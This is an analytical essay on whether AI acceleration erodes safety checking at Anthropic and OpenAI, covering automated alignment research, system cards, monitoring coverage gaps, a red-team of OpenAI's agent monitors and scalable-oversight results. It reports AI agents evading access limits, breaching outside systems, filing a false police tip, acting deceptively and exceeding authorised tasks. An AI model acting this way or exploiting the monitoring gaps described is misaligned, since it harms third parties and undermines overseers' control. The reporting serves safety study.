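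Even in ordinary research, AI can save time without reducing the amount of reading. A researcher who asks an AI agent to search the literature may get 10 to 50 references after ten minutes. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) points out that she no longer has to select the references but still has to read them. If she now runs five such searches a day, she has more to read than before.

### The case for automating anyway

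Leike argues that automation will help even if AI never becomes good at judging which research is worth doing. His team spends very little of its time on those decisions and much more on engineering. If AI does all the engineering, each researcher can achieve far more.

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours a week on one project, 36 on engineering and four on judgement. If AI took over all the engineering, she could run ten projects a week and give each four hours of judgement. Her total time on judgement would rise tenfold, but each project would get no more than before. She could instead give each project eight hours by running only five. Leike's argument shows that she would have time to do this, but gives no reason to expect that she would choose to.

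He also reports an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies that the managers thought the tools made each remaining person about 11–33% more productive. The poll took place around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and today's models would probably be worth more. The question was hypothetical, but the trade they accepted would leave a team with similar output and fewer people to check it.

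Leike's larger claim is that people need to verify only that an AI is as good as they are at alignment research and can be trusted to do it. They don't have to align a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) themselves. He expects researchers to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level system in their own field. They could also ask it to repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

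A reader challenges this last idea in a comment beneath the essay. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because different groups make different mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so repeating an experiment may repeat the error. The project also involves many small judgements, from what the code measures to which patterns the agent thinks are worth reporting, and there are too many for anyone to double-check. Leike would presumably reply that people can check samples, but this works less well for rare and subtle errors than for common ones.

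The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more detailed account of how automation could improve checking itself. In an essay on automating alignment research, he distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate them:

- In "number go up" work, a score measures progress.
- In normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments.
- In conceptual work, such as deciding what an aligned system would be or which dangers matter most, people can only think and argue.

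Much of alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part because people have a good record of telling sound experiments from bad ones. He would then use large numbers of automated experiments to improve evaluation methods, which would help people evaluate conceptual research. Some experiments would test scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too hard for people to check unaided. Others would study how models work internally, or whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

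For example, agents could plant errors in hundreds of research reports and measure how many a person finds per hour when working alone, with an AI assistant, or after hearing two AIs argue. A method that doubled this number would double the person's checking speed. Carlsmith's proposal would therefore use automation to speed up checking. Checking speed has to grow faster than production for each unit of output to get more scrutiny. The April study attempted this kind of research, since weak-to-strong supervision is a possible method of oversight.

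Carlsmith doesn't assume that developers will make this choice. He sees an extremely serious danger that they will have AI systems capable of excellent safety research but not give the work enough time, staff or computing power. He also thinks people could evaluate automated research while it continues and step in only when they find a problem. That would avoid delays, but it requires them to notice the problem before anyone relies on the result.

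### Why capabilities may speed up first

Even if safety researchers do more checking, they could still fall behind the systems they are checking. Suppose automation makes safety research twice as fast, but makes research that increases AI's capabilities ten times as fast. Each advance in capability would then get a fifth of the safety work it used to get.

Lermen expects a gap of this kind because capability research is easier to score. An AI agent can check whether a change to a model helped it solve more programming problems, and a correct solution is harder to fake than good intentions. On one widely used programming benchmark, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. No comparable score measures whether a model is honest when nothing suggests it is being watched. Models can often detect when they are being tested, so a good result may only show how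 they behave in tests. Companies also have more to gain from a more capable model.

Both Anthropic studies partly answer this, since the researchers turned safety problems into scores and then made rapid progress. Leike gives other examples, such as measuring progress on controlling untrustworthy AI by how often automated attacks succeed. But researchers chose those problems because they already had a score. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

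Capability research has its own obstacles. Training a large model takes a lot of computing time, which adding AI researchers can't shorten much, whereas the August agents could test a safety method on a small model in half an hour. As AI agents take on tasks that last for weeks, finding out whether a new model is better at them will also take longer, while many safety experiments need only minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues doubt that safety research will keep this advantage in speed, because harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

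*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a safety researcher's experience of this problem. When the researcher moved experiments from toy models to real ones, training took longer and evaluations became less clear, and the researcher lowered an earlier estimate of how much AI would help. The revised guess was that another 6–12 months of better tools might make the work 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a year earlier.

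Another reason for hope, according to Carlsmith, is that companies will pay for better ways to evaluate AI's work because they want to automate medicine, product design and business strategy, where success is also hard to measure. Alignment researchers could then use the same methods. He worries that they may come too late, after AI has begun to accelerate capability research.

The capability work that is easiest to score will probably speed up before most safety work does. The size of the gap is much less clear. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers only well-defined tasks, and there appears to be no similar estimate for safety research.

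### When many results share one mistake

Someone eventually has to decide whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automation could make this judgement worse even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

Some tasks in safety research have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much more capable one. When people train AI on their own judgements of this kind of work, the AI learns to produce what they approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. A reviewer might therefore find fewer errors per hour in AI-made research than in a colleague's,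 even if both contain the same number.

Combining results is also a problem when experiments share assumptions. Suppose ten experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if the errors all come from the same faulty assumption. Agents built on the same model, trained on the same data and reading the same papers are likely to share assumptions. In the August study, 98% of the methods that Claude proposed on sycophancy used the same published technique. A hundred more experiments like these could make a safety report much longer while adding hardly any evidence.

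In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, because a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They also doubt that existing scalable oversight methods can handle shared errors.

Chen and colleagues answer that their study avoids part of the problem because they use a benchmark to test whether a method works, so no fallible person has to judge it. This is a good reply for the ten failures they studied, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. They acknowledge this when they call the benchmarks only proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

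Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety assessment needs conceptual judgement as well as experiments, but they differ on how much of that judgement people will have to hand over to AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher mainly with the kind of empirical work they already do, and that they won't need much AI help with the judgement required to put the evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to assemble more and more of these assessments, in terms increasingly unfamiliar to people.

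If Carlsmith is right, researchers could save enough time on experiments to weigh the evidence properly. But if they use that time to run more experiments, they will have more evidence to weigh, and it will be harder to notice that much of it depends on the same assumption.

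## Are frontier models checked more closely, or are there just more of them?

Developers have to weigh the safety evidence every time they release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). They now do this much more often. Anthropic released six Claude models in 2023 and at least 16 in the first eleven months of 2026. If the total amount of checking had stayed the same, each model would now get well under half as much as before. But the total has grown too, so each model gets less checking only if the total has grown more slowly than the number of releases.

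The table compares the number of Claude releases with what is known about testing at Anthropic and OpenAI. Besides METR, the outside testers it lists are Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Irregular, a security company; and Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare.

| Year | Claude models released | Safety reports on them | Known testing time at OpenAI | Examples of outside testers |
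|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 1, covering three models | Six months (GPT-4) | Several groups (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 6 | 3 | Not known | Apollo Research (OpenAI's o1) |
| 2025 | 7 | 6 | Days, for some testers (o3) | METR and Irregular (OpenAI's GPT-5) |
| 2026 | At least 16 | 7 by the end of June | At least 27 days (GPT-6 Astra) | Eleos AI Research (Claude Mythos Preview) |

### Counting models and pages

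The Claude figures up to June 2026 come from systems-analysis.ru's reference list, *Anthropic's large language models*. Figures for later releases come from Anthropic's announcements and safety reports. The totals depend on what counts as a model, because Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable, with stricter safeguards, and as Mythos, for approved users. Counting each Fable-Mythos pair as one model lowers the 2026 total to 13, still nearly twice the 2025 figure.

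OpenAI's releases are harder to count. In late November, the eight latest documents on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included reports on an image generator, an image classifier and a specialised cybersecurity model. Four of the eight were addenda or updates to earlier reports. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has an addendum to the report on GPT-6 Astra. An addendum makes sense if the two models differ little, but a long series of small changes could add up to a model that nobody has tested from scratch.

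Safety reports, which both companies call system cards, describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Three of Anthropic's six models in 2023 shared one report, and the other three had none. Every later model on the list has its own report, a shared one or an addendum. Coverage rose from half of Anthropic's models to all of them while releases became more frequent. If new models had simply crowded out the checks, coverage would have fallen. But a model counts as covered whether its report describes months of tests or a few days.

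The reports have also become very long. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. At two minutes a page, it takes more than ten hours to read. Page counts are a poor measure of scrutiny, though, because an automated test can produce ten pages of charts with almost no human time, while a week of careful expert work may produce a single paragraph.

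In the June report, Anthropic disclosed that tests had found the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company largely fixed these problems by changing the standing instructions that the model receives in the Claude app, and left retraining for future releases. The tests led to a repair, but they didn't stop the release.

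Long reports also need checking. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected two model names and removed a quotation attributed to the wrong model. It also revised its account of Eleos AI Research's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. These corrections are small, though the last suggests that Eleos's findings were still changing around the time of release.

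Readers also have limited time. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed commentary on Anthropic's report of more than 200 pages about those models, concentrates on what changed since the previous models because such reports now appear so often. This is sensible, but it means that a weak argument nobody questioned in one report is likely to go unread in the next.

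### What outside testers can do

A tester's name in a safety report shows that someone outside the company had access to the model, but not how many people tested it, for how long, or whether they could have delayed the release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside checks. Some groups run their own tests, which for GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory biology and cyberattacks. Other groups review OpenAI's methods, and individual experts try the model on problems from their own field and fill in a survey. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards, and several could read the model's written reasoning, which ordinary users can't do. An hour of testing with that access can reveal more than many hours with the public product.

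OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. But the contracts limit what the public learns. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. These terms are understandable for an unreleased product, but they mean that a tester's silence doesn't show that the tester was satisfied.

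### From six months to a few days

The best-known evidence that faster testing led to earlier releases is a Financial Times report from April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while people testing OpenAI's o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and that "reckless" was one tester's word.

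OpenAI credited efficiency gains from automated tests, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. If automation had made testing about 26 times faster, one week would have allowed as much checking as six months. But people involved in the work described less thorough tests and too few resources. If they were right, OpenAI shortened the schedule by more than automation had sped up the checking.

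Sources also told the newspaper that OpenAI wanted to release models sooner to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. That would be a clear case of absorption, with the saved time going into an earlier launch. But nobody has published how many hours people spent testing either model, and calendar time is a rough substitute. Ten people testing for six months put in about as many hours as 250 people testing for one week.

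The report also described two ways testing had become shallower, regardless of how many hours it took. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could retrain its models to help make biological weapons, but had reportedly done so only for older, weaker models. This check requires special datasets and outside experts. Testers also often worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models.

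OpenAI has since done better on the retraining tests at least once. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its researchers retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside experts then spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed the procedure in response. The experts didn't repeat the experiments, because few organisations outside the largest laboratories have the computers and skills to do that.

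It is less clear how long OpenAI now tests a model before release. According to a statement quoted by the blog thezvi, the company determined on 7 August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it released the model on 3 September. The 27 days between those dates are a minimum for the testing period, since some testing must have come before the finding. They don't show how long any outside tester had the model, so we can't compare them directly with the time testers had with o3.

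Automation has made larger tests possible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra reports results from more than 54,000 simulated tasks of the kind the company's staff give to Codex, its coding agent. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 4,500 hours, or more than two working years. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

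The fall in flags probably reflects a real improvement, as other alignment tests also favoured Astra. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the fall could come from behaviour the monitors no longer detect. A larger test doesn't remove that doubt. In its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly refers to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests.

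### Millions of sessions, a thousand cases

Testing before release covers a model's behaviour in prepared situations. Developers also need to know what their AI agents do in daily use inside the company. The agents produce more than any human supervisor could read. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that an AI monitor had read tens of millions of sessions by the company's internal coding agents and passed about 1,000 of them to people.

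"Tens of millions" leaves a wide range for the ratio:

| Sessions read by the monitor | Share passed to people | Human time per session, at one hour per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.36 seconds |
| 30 million | 1 in 30,000 | 0.12 seconds |
| 90 million | 1 in 90,000 | 0.04 seconds |

Assuming each case takes an hour, the 1,000 cases would take one person 25 working weeks. Spending five minutes on each of 10 million sessions would instead have taken about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. No company would have hired enough readers for that, so without the monitor, people would have looked at almost none of these sessions.

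Each session gets much more scrutiny than it would if the agents ran unwatched, and machines do almost all of the added checking. But people may scrutinize each piece of work less than they did when they wrote the code themselves and colleagues reviewed it. Most of the sessions also happen only because agents made the work easy. The monitor therefore shows that machine checking can grow along with output, but not that anyone spent saved time on more checking.

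People also divide their attention very unevenly between sessions. They might spend an hour on a flagged session and no time on an unflagged one, which is efficient if the monitor flags the right ones. They would struggle to check whether it does by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains a serious problem that the monitor missed. Ten million sessions would then contain 100 such problems, but someone who read 3,000 unflagged sessions at random would have only a 3% chance of finding one.

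Developers therefore need other ways to test a monitor. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists testing on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and having testers try to defeat the system. It also describes several layers of automated checks that run before any person responds. Under this arrangement, people mostly judge cases that AI has already selected and investigated.

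### How much of the work is monitored?

Even a good monitor can't flag problems in sessions that are never sent to it. David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in July and August 2026, partly to estimate how much of the agents' work the monitors covered. They report their results in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026).

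*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that about 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. Staff can also build agents that call OpenAI's models directly. For models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, only an estimated 75–94% of this direct traffic was eligible, and METR considered that range very uncertain.

Even a small share can include many sessions: if traffic were counted in sessions, 0.8% of 10 million would be 80,000, or 80 times as many as the monitor had passed to people by March. Which sessions are in the gap also matters more than their share of the total. A gap made up of routine formatting jobs would be fairly harmless, unlike one made up of unusual projects with access to sensitive systems.

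The largest gap in monitoring was in training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often with access to tools, and is rewarded for good results. Rein and Kaufman found that these runs were not being monitored when their test began on 21 July. In August, OpenAI described its earlier monitoring as "especially focused" on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI was describing its priorities and Rein and Kaufman were describing the monitoring in place on that date.

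Coverage has since grown. In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. By October, it was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as Astra, as well as all outside customers' use of Astra with tools.

### A fifth more computing, and half an hour to decide

In the August statement, OpenAI estimated that its monitors used about 20% as much computing power as the activity they monitored. If the agents do four times as much work and this ratio holds, the monitors will do four times as much checking, and each piece of work will get as much automated checking as before. A team with an elasticity of substitution of zero would also keep checking in fixed proportion to work.

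A laboratory with a fixed supply of computers for agents and their monitors would have to give up about a sixth of the agents' work to run this monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems.

Human time is harder to increase. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Suppose there are ten such alarms a day, and one person from each team spends the full half hour on each alarm. That takes 15 hours of staff time a day. If the number of alarms grows fourfold with the agents' work, it takes 60 hours, or the full working day of more than seven people.

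The rule about pausing matters because it determines what happens when there aren't enough people to review the work. In an ordinary code review queue, a shortage of reviewers tends to mean longer waits or quicker reviews. Under this rule, work that nobody can clear is supposed to stop, so a shortage should reduce the company's output before it reduces scrutiny.

Tired staff may still dismiss alarms too easily, especially if a pause delays an expensive training run. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon warned that people stop looking at alerts after reading too many false or minor ones. OpenAI could check for this by recording how often staff dismiss alarms and later reverse the decision.

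### Training and access on hold

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026 because its checks had fallen behind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. The company had built its usual pre-release tests for shorter tasks, and they missed new kinds of failure that appeared once staff began using the model.

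In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. The model got around restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up, and also published the results as a pull request on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen the method, and a series of record-breaking entries later used it.

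OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so the results are encouraging but not conclusive. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published the account in July.

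A larger pause came after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models, including Astra, for two weeks to strengthen security and extend monitoring. It then allowed Astra to train only in settings that met stricter requirements, which left a significant number of workloads on hold. OpenAI's largest planned run, for a later model, stayed on hold for longer while smaller experiments continued. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, has a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

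These pauses are good evidence that checking can slow development, at least for a while. Altman told a journalist that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Thezvi quotes Joshua Saxe, who attributed the decision mainly to self-interest, since no company wants models that hack its own systems and expose it to lawsuits. Either concern about misalignment or self-interest would explain a pause after an incident. But the extra scrutiny came because something had gone wrong, and there is no sign that OpenAI had set aside time saved by AI for it.

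The pause was also partial. Altman still expected to release strong new models soon, and Astra came out in September. The pause mostly delayed models further in the future, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest case of a check stopping a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, a safety leader at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

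A year and a half earlier, testers had complained that they had only days to examine a model. In this case, the developer cancelled a launch that was weeks away because of test results, despite the cost and strong competitors. This would be hard to explain if safety testing were only a formality.

The cancellation didn't reduce the number of releases by much. GPT-6.1 Terra came out with its addendum, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. If Astra replaced the shelved model, customers waited at most about seven weeks longer. OpenAI may have used those weeks well, or it may have made a quick fix aimed at the tests the earlier model had failed. To tell which, one would need to know how Astra did on tests its developers had not seen.

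### Months between an incident and its disclosure

Some failures took much longer to come to light. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a portal for Australian Medicare data in June 2026 and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The website's operators marked the tip as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

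Neither the company statements nor the press reports attribute these delays to having too few people to read too many records. Each delay includes the time a company took to notice the incident and the time it then took to investigate, consult lawyers and decide whom to tell. More reviewers would shorten the first part but might not shorten the second much. To separate the two, a company would have to publish the dates when each incident happened, when somebody noticed it, and when the company told the people affected.

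OpenAI began publishing such cases in September, when *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came out with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. By 16 October, Fortune had counted 19 cases, most of which happened in May or June. A typical case therefore became public two and a half to five and a half months after it happened.

The growing number of published cases is ambiguous, as restatements are in auditing. Agents may be misbehaving more often, monitors may be catching more of the misbehavior, or OpenAI may be disclosing cases it used to keep private. The cases from May and June came before OpenAI widened its monitoring in August, so they are a poor guide to how quickly it would notice a similar incident now.

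### Three months to review one section

Careful checking by outside experts remains slow. METR published its review of a single section of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May 2026, between ten and fourteen weeks after the report appeared. The section covered whether AI that automates research could lead to a catastrophe.

METR's expert reviewers found two problems that no benchmark would have revealed, because both were in the reasoning and not in the model. One employee had left a survey question blank, and Anthropic had counted the blank as a "no". In a small survey, one answer can matter. METR also objected that the argument considered only the full automation of research, although AI could speed up research a great deal, and create some of the same risks, well before that point.

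METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. It agreed largely because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

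By the time the review came out, Anthropic had released three more models. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, was its most capable model so far, and METR's conclusion did not extend to it. The next, Opus 4.8, followed 20 days later. If such a review takes three months, a team doing one at a time could have covered two of the seven safety reports Anthropic published in the first half of the year.

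Reading took up only part of those weeks. METR used confidential material, exchanged views with Anthropic and wrote a second version of the review to match changes the company planned to make. AI might speed up the reading and the checking of figures, but it wouldn't much shorten a negotiation about what an outsider may publish.

The test of OpenAI's monitoring went similarly. In three weeks, two people with access to the company's code interviewed about a dozen staff and wrote a 61-page internal report. The public summary appeared ten weeks after they finished. It described the system as it was on 21 July, but OpenAI had changed it considerably by the time the summary came out. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two testers have not verified this.

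Apollo Research wants to reduce such delays by placing independent evaluators inside the companies, and has announced a pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that these evaluators test specific claims, such as whether monitors run wherever the company uses agents. Because the evaluators would already have access, they could start testing a new model or monitor as soon as it arrived. There would still need to be enough of them to keep up with the releases, and an expert who works inside one company has less time to check the others.

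## Can AI do the checking, so that human hours matter less?

The transport comparison has a serious weakness. A driver who wants to go further has to spend the extra time in the car herself, but a laboratory can hand a review to an AI model and run a thousand copies overnight. If machine checking grows as fast as machine output, every item can get as much scrutiny as before without people spending more time on review.

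In the model of a team that divides its day between producing and checking, each unit of work gets less scrutiny only if AI speeds up producing more than checking, which supports this objection. Checking is often easier than producing. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is correct takes only a minute.

### A proof that nobody had to read

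Mathematics offers the best case for machine checking. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before.

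The code ran to about 17 million lines, and the written versions to more than 250,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one person would need over four working years to read the text once. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Its checks answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. A Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), gives the details:

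- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis? The code took it from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already reviewed it repeatedly.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of researchers compiled it separately, without errors, and got identical proof files.
- Does it prove that exact statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that relied only on Mathlib.
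- Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Lean's own checker and several others, written independently, all accepted it.

People still had to do the first of these checks, but experts had done it before the proof existed. The time it takes depends on the length of the statement, which is short, so a proof ten times as long would have needed more computing but hardly any more human time. Human reviewing hours therefore did not limit how much proof the community could check.

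The certificate has a narrow scope. Alpöge's release also covers a more general form of the hypothesis, which the community did not check. Torres points out that the checks don't explain the proof either. A mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true still has years of reading to do.

Machine checking also helps with work that nobody has translated into Lean. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that discards invalid solutions before experts see them, while trying to keep all the valid ones. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate proofs are correct, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong ones without losing a correct one. The expert then reads 24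 proofs instead of 100, so she can cover about four times as many candidates, but her workload still grows with the number that arrive.

### Twelve minutes out of sixty

In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a program can run on many processors. Any part of the program that has to run one step at a time sets a minimum running time, however many processors share the rest. Similarly, when people and machines share a review, the part that people have to do sets a minimum time for the whole review, however fast the machines do the rest.

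Suppose a full review takes 60 minutes. Twelve of them need human judgement, such as deciding whether an experiment answers the right question. AI can do the other 48 minutes' worth *s* times faster:

time per item = 12 + 48 ÷ s

If *s* is 4, a review takes 24 minutes, so one person covers 2.5 times as many items as before. If *s* is 48, it takes 13 minutes and she covers 4.6 times as many. Even if the machine's part becomes instant, she still needs 12 minutes for each item, and can cover at most five times as many. In general,

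largest possible gain = full review time ÷ human part

This is Amdahl's law applied to reviewing. If AI also multiplies the number of items by ten, one person can check only half of them to the old standard, and the rest get only the AI's part of the check. To cover them all, the team has to double its human reviewing hours or cut the human part of each check by half, to six minutes.

| Human part of a 60-minute review | Largest possible gain | Share fully checked if items grow tenfold | Share fully checked if items grow a hundredfold |
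|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 times | 20% | 2% |
| 12 minutes | 5 times | 50% | 5% |
| 6 minutes | 10 times | 100% | 10% |
| 1 minute | 60 times | 100% | 60% |
| 36 seconds | 100 times | 100% | 100% |

Making the AI faster soon stops helping much, because once its part of a check takes a minute, more speed can save at most that minute. Halving the human part nearly doubles how much one person can check.

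The human share of the checking was large in the few cases where researchers have measured something like it. Radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did 44% fewer readings with AI, so each reading covered about 1.8 times as many women. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each review took as long as before, a person could cover at most 2.6 times as much work from the first system and 3.4 times as much from the second. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human time it will need.

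The time people spend checking can also grow when AI takes over the rest of the checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that each further improvement in error detection takes more effort than the last. If AI does the easy part, people are left with the hardest judgements, and 12 minutes of their time may turn into 20. They also have to read whatever the AI reviewer reports.

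### Does the human part grow with the task?

Amdahl's law limits a reviewer only if each additional item needs some of her time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that this is usually so, and that human effort also grows in proportion to the size of a task. The model treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A fraction ν of them are "novel", meaning the AI can't infer what the person wants and she has to specify it. She also spends time checking output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces, and each of these takes a roughly constant amount of effort per decision:

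human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + dividing) × E

Better AI lowers the numbers in the brackets, but as long as any of them is above zero, a task twice as large takes twice the human effort. In one simulation, 30% of decisions were novel, and specifying each of these took one unit of human effort. A task of 5,000 decisions took about 4,200 units with an average agent and about 1,800 with a much better one, which made fewer errors and corrected most of them itself. About 1,500 of those 1,800 units went into specifying the novel decisions. Even when an AI does nearly all of the checking, someone still has to decide what counts as a correct result.

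Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is an assumption and describes when it would fail. In formal mathematics, machines can check the output with almost no human effort. An agent that learned during a task might also need fewer instructions over time. If the chance that a decision needs human input were inversely proportional to the number of decisions already made, a person would make about 7 decisions in a task of 1,000 and 10 in a task of 10,000. Liang cites several studies of programmers as consistent with the model, but doesn't use any of them to measure how human effort changes with task size.

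Proportional growth in checking is also less of an obstacle when agents make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a person checks often enough to keep each stretch of work between checks at least 80% reliable. By Liang's formula, the person checks every 22 steps, or every 223 if the agent gets 99.9% of steps right. Liang writes that checks become less frequent only logarithmically as agents improve, but in this formula their frequency falls almost in proportion to the error rate. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can therefore do about ten times as much work with the same number of human checks, provided that people know its error rate.

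### When the checker is weaker than the system it checks

In one form of scalable oversight, people supervise strong AI systems through weaker ones they already trust. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how well a weaker overseer does against a stronger opponent in four games. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one time in eleven.

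Each model also got separate Elo ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game, because a model may be better at one than at the other. Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among a group of players | 13.5% |
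| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

These estimates allow the overseer to work in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so a chain of four stages, each with an 80% chance of success, works only 41% of the time. Debate has the best result, but a judge choosing between the two sides at random would be right about half the time. All four rates were lower for more capable systems.

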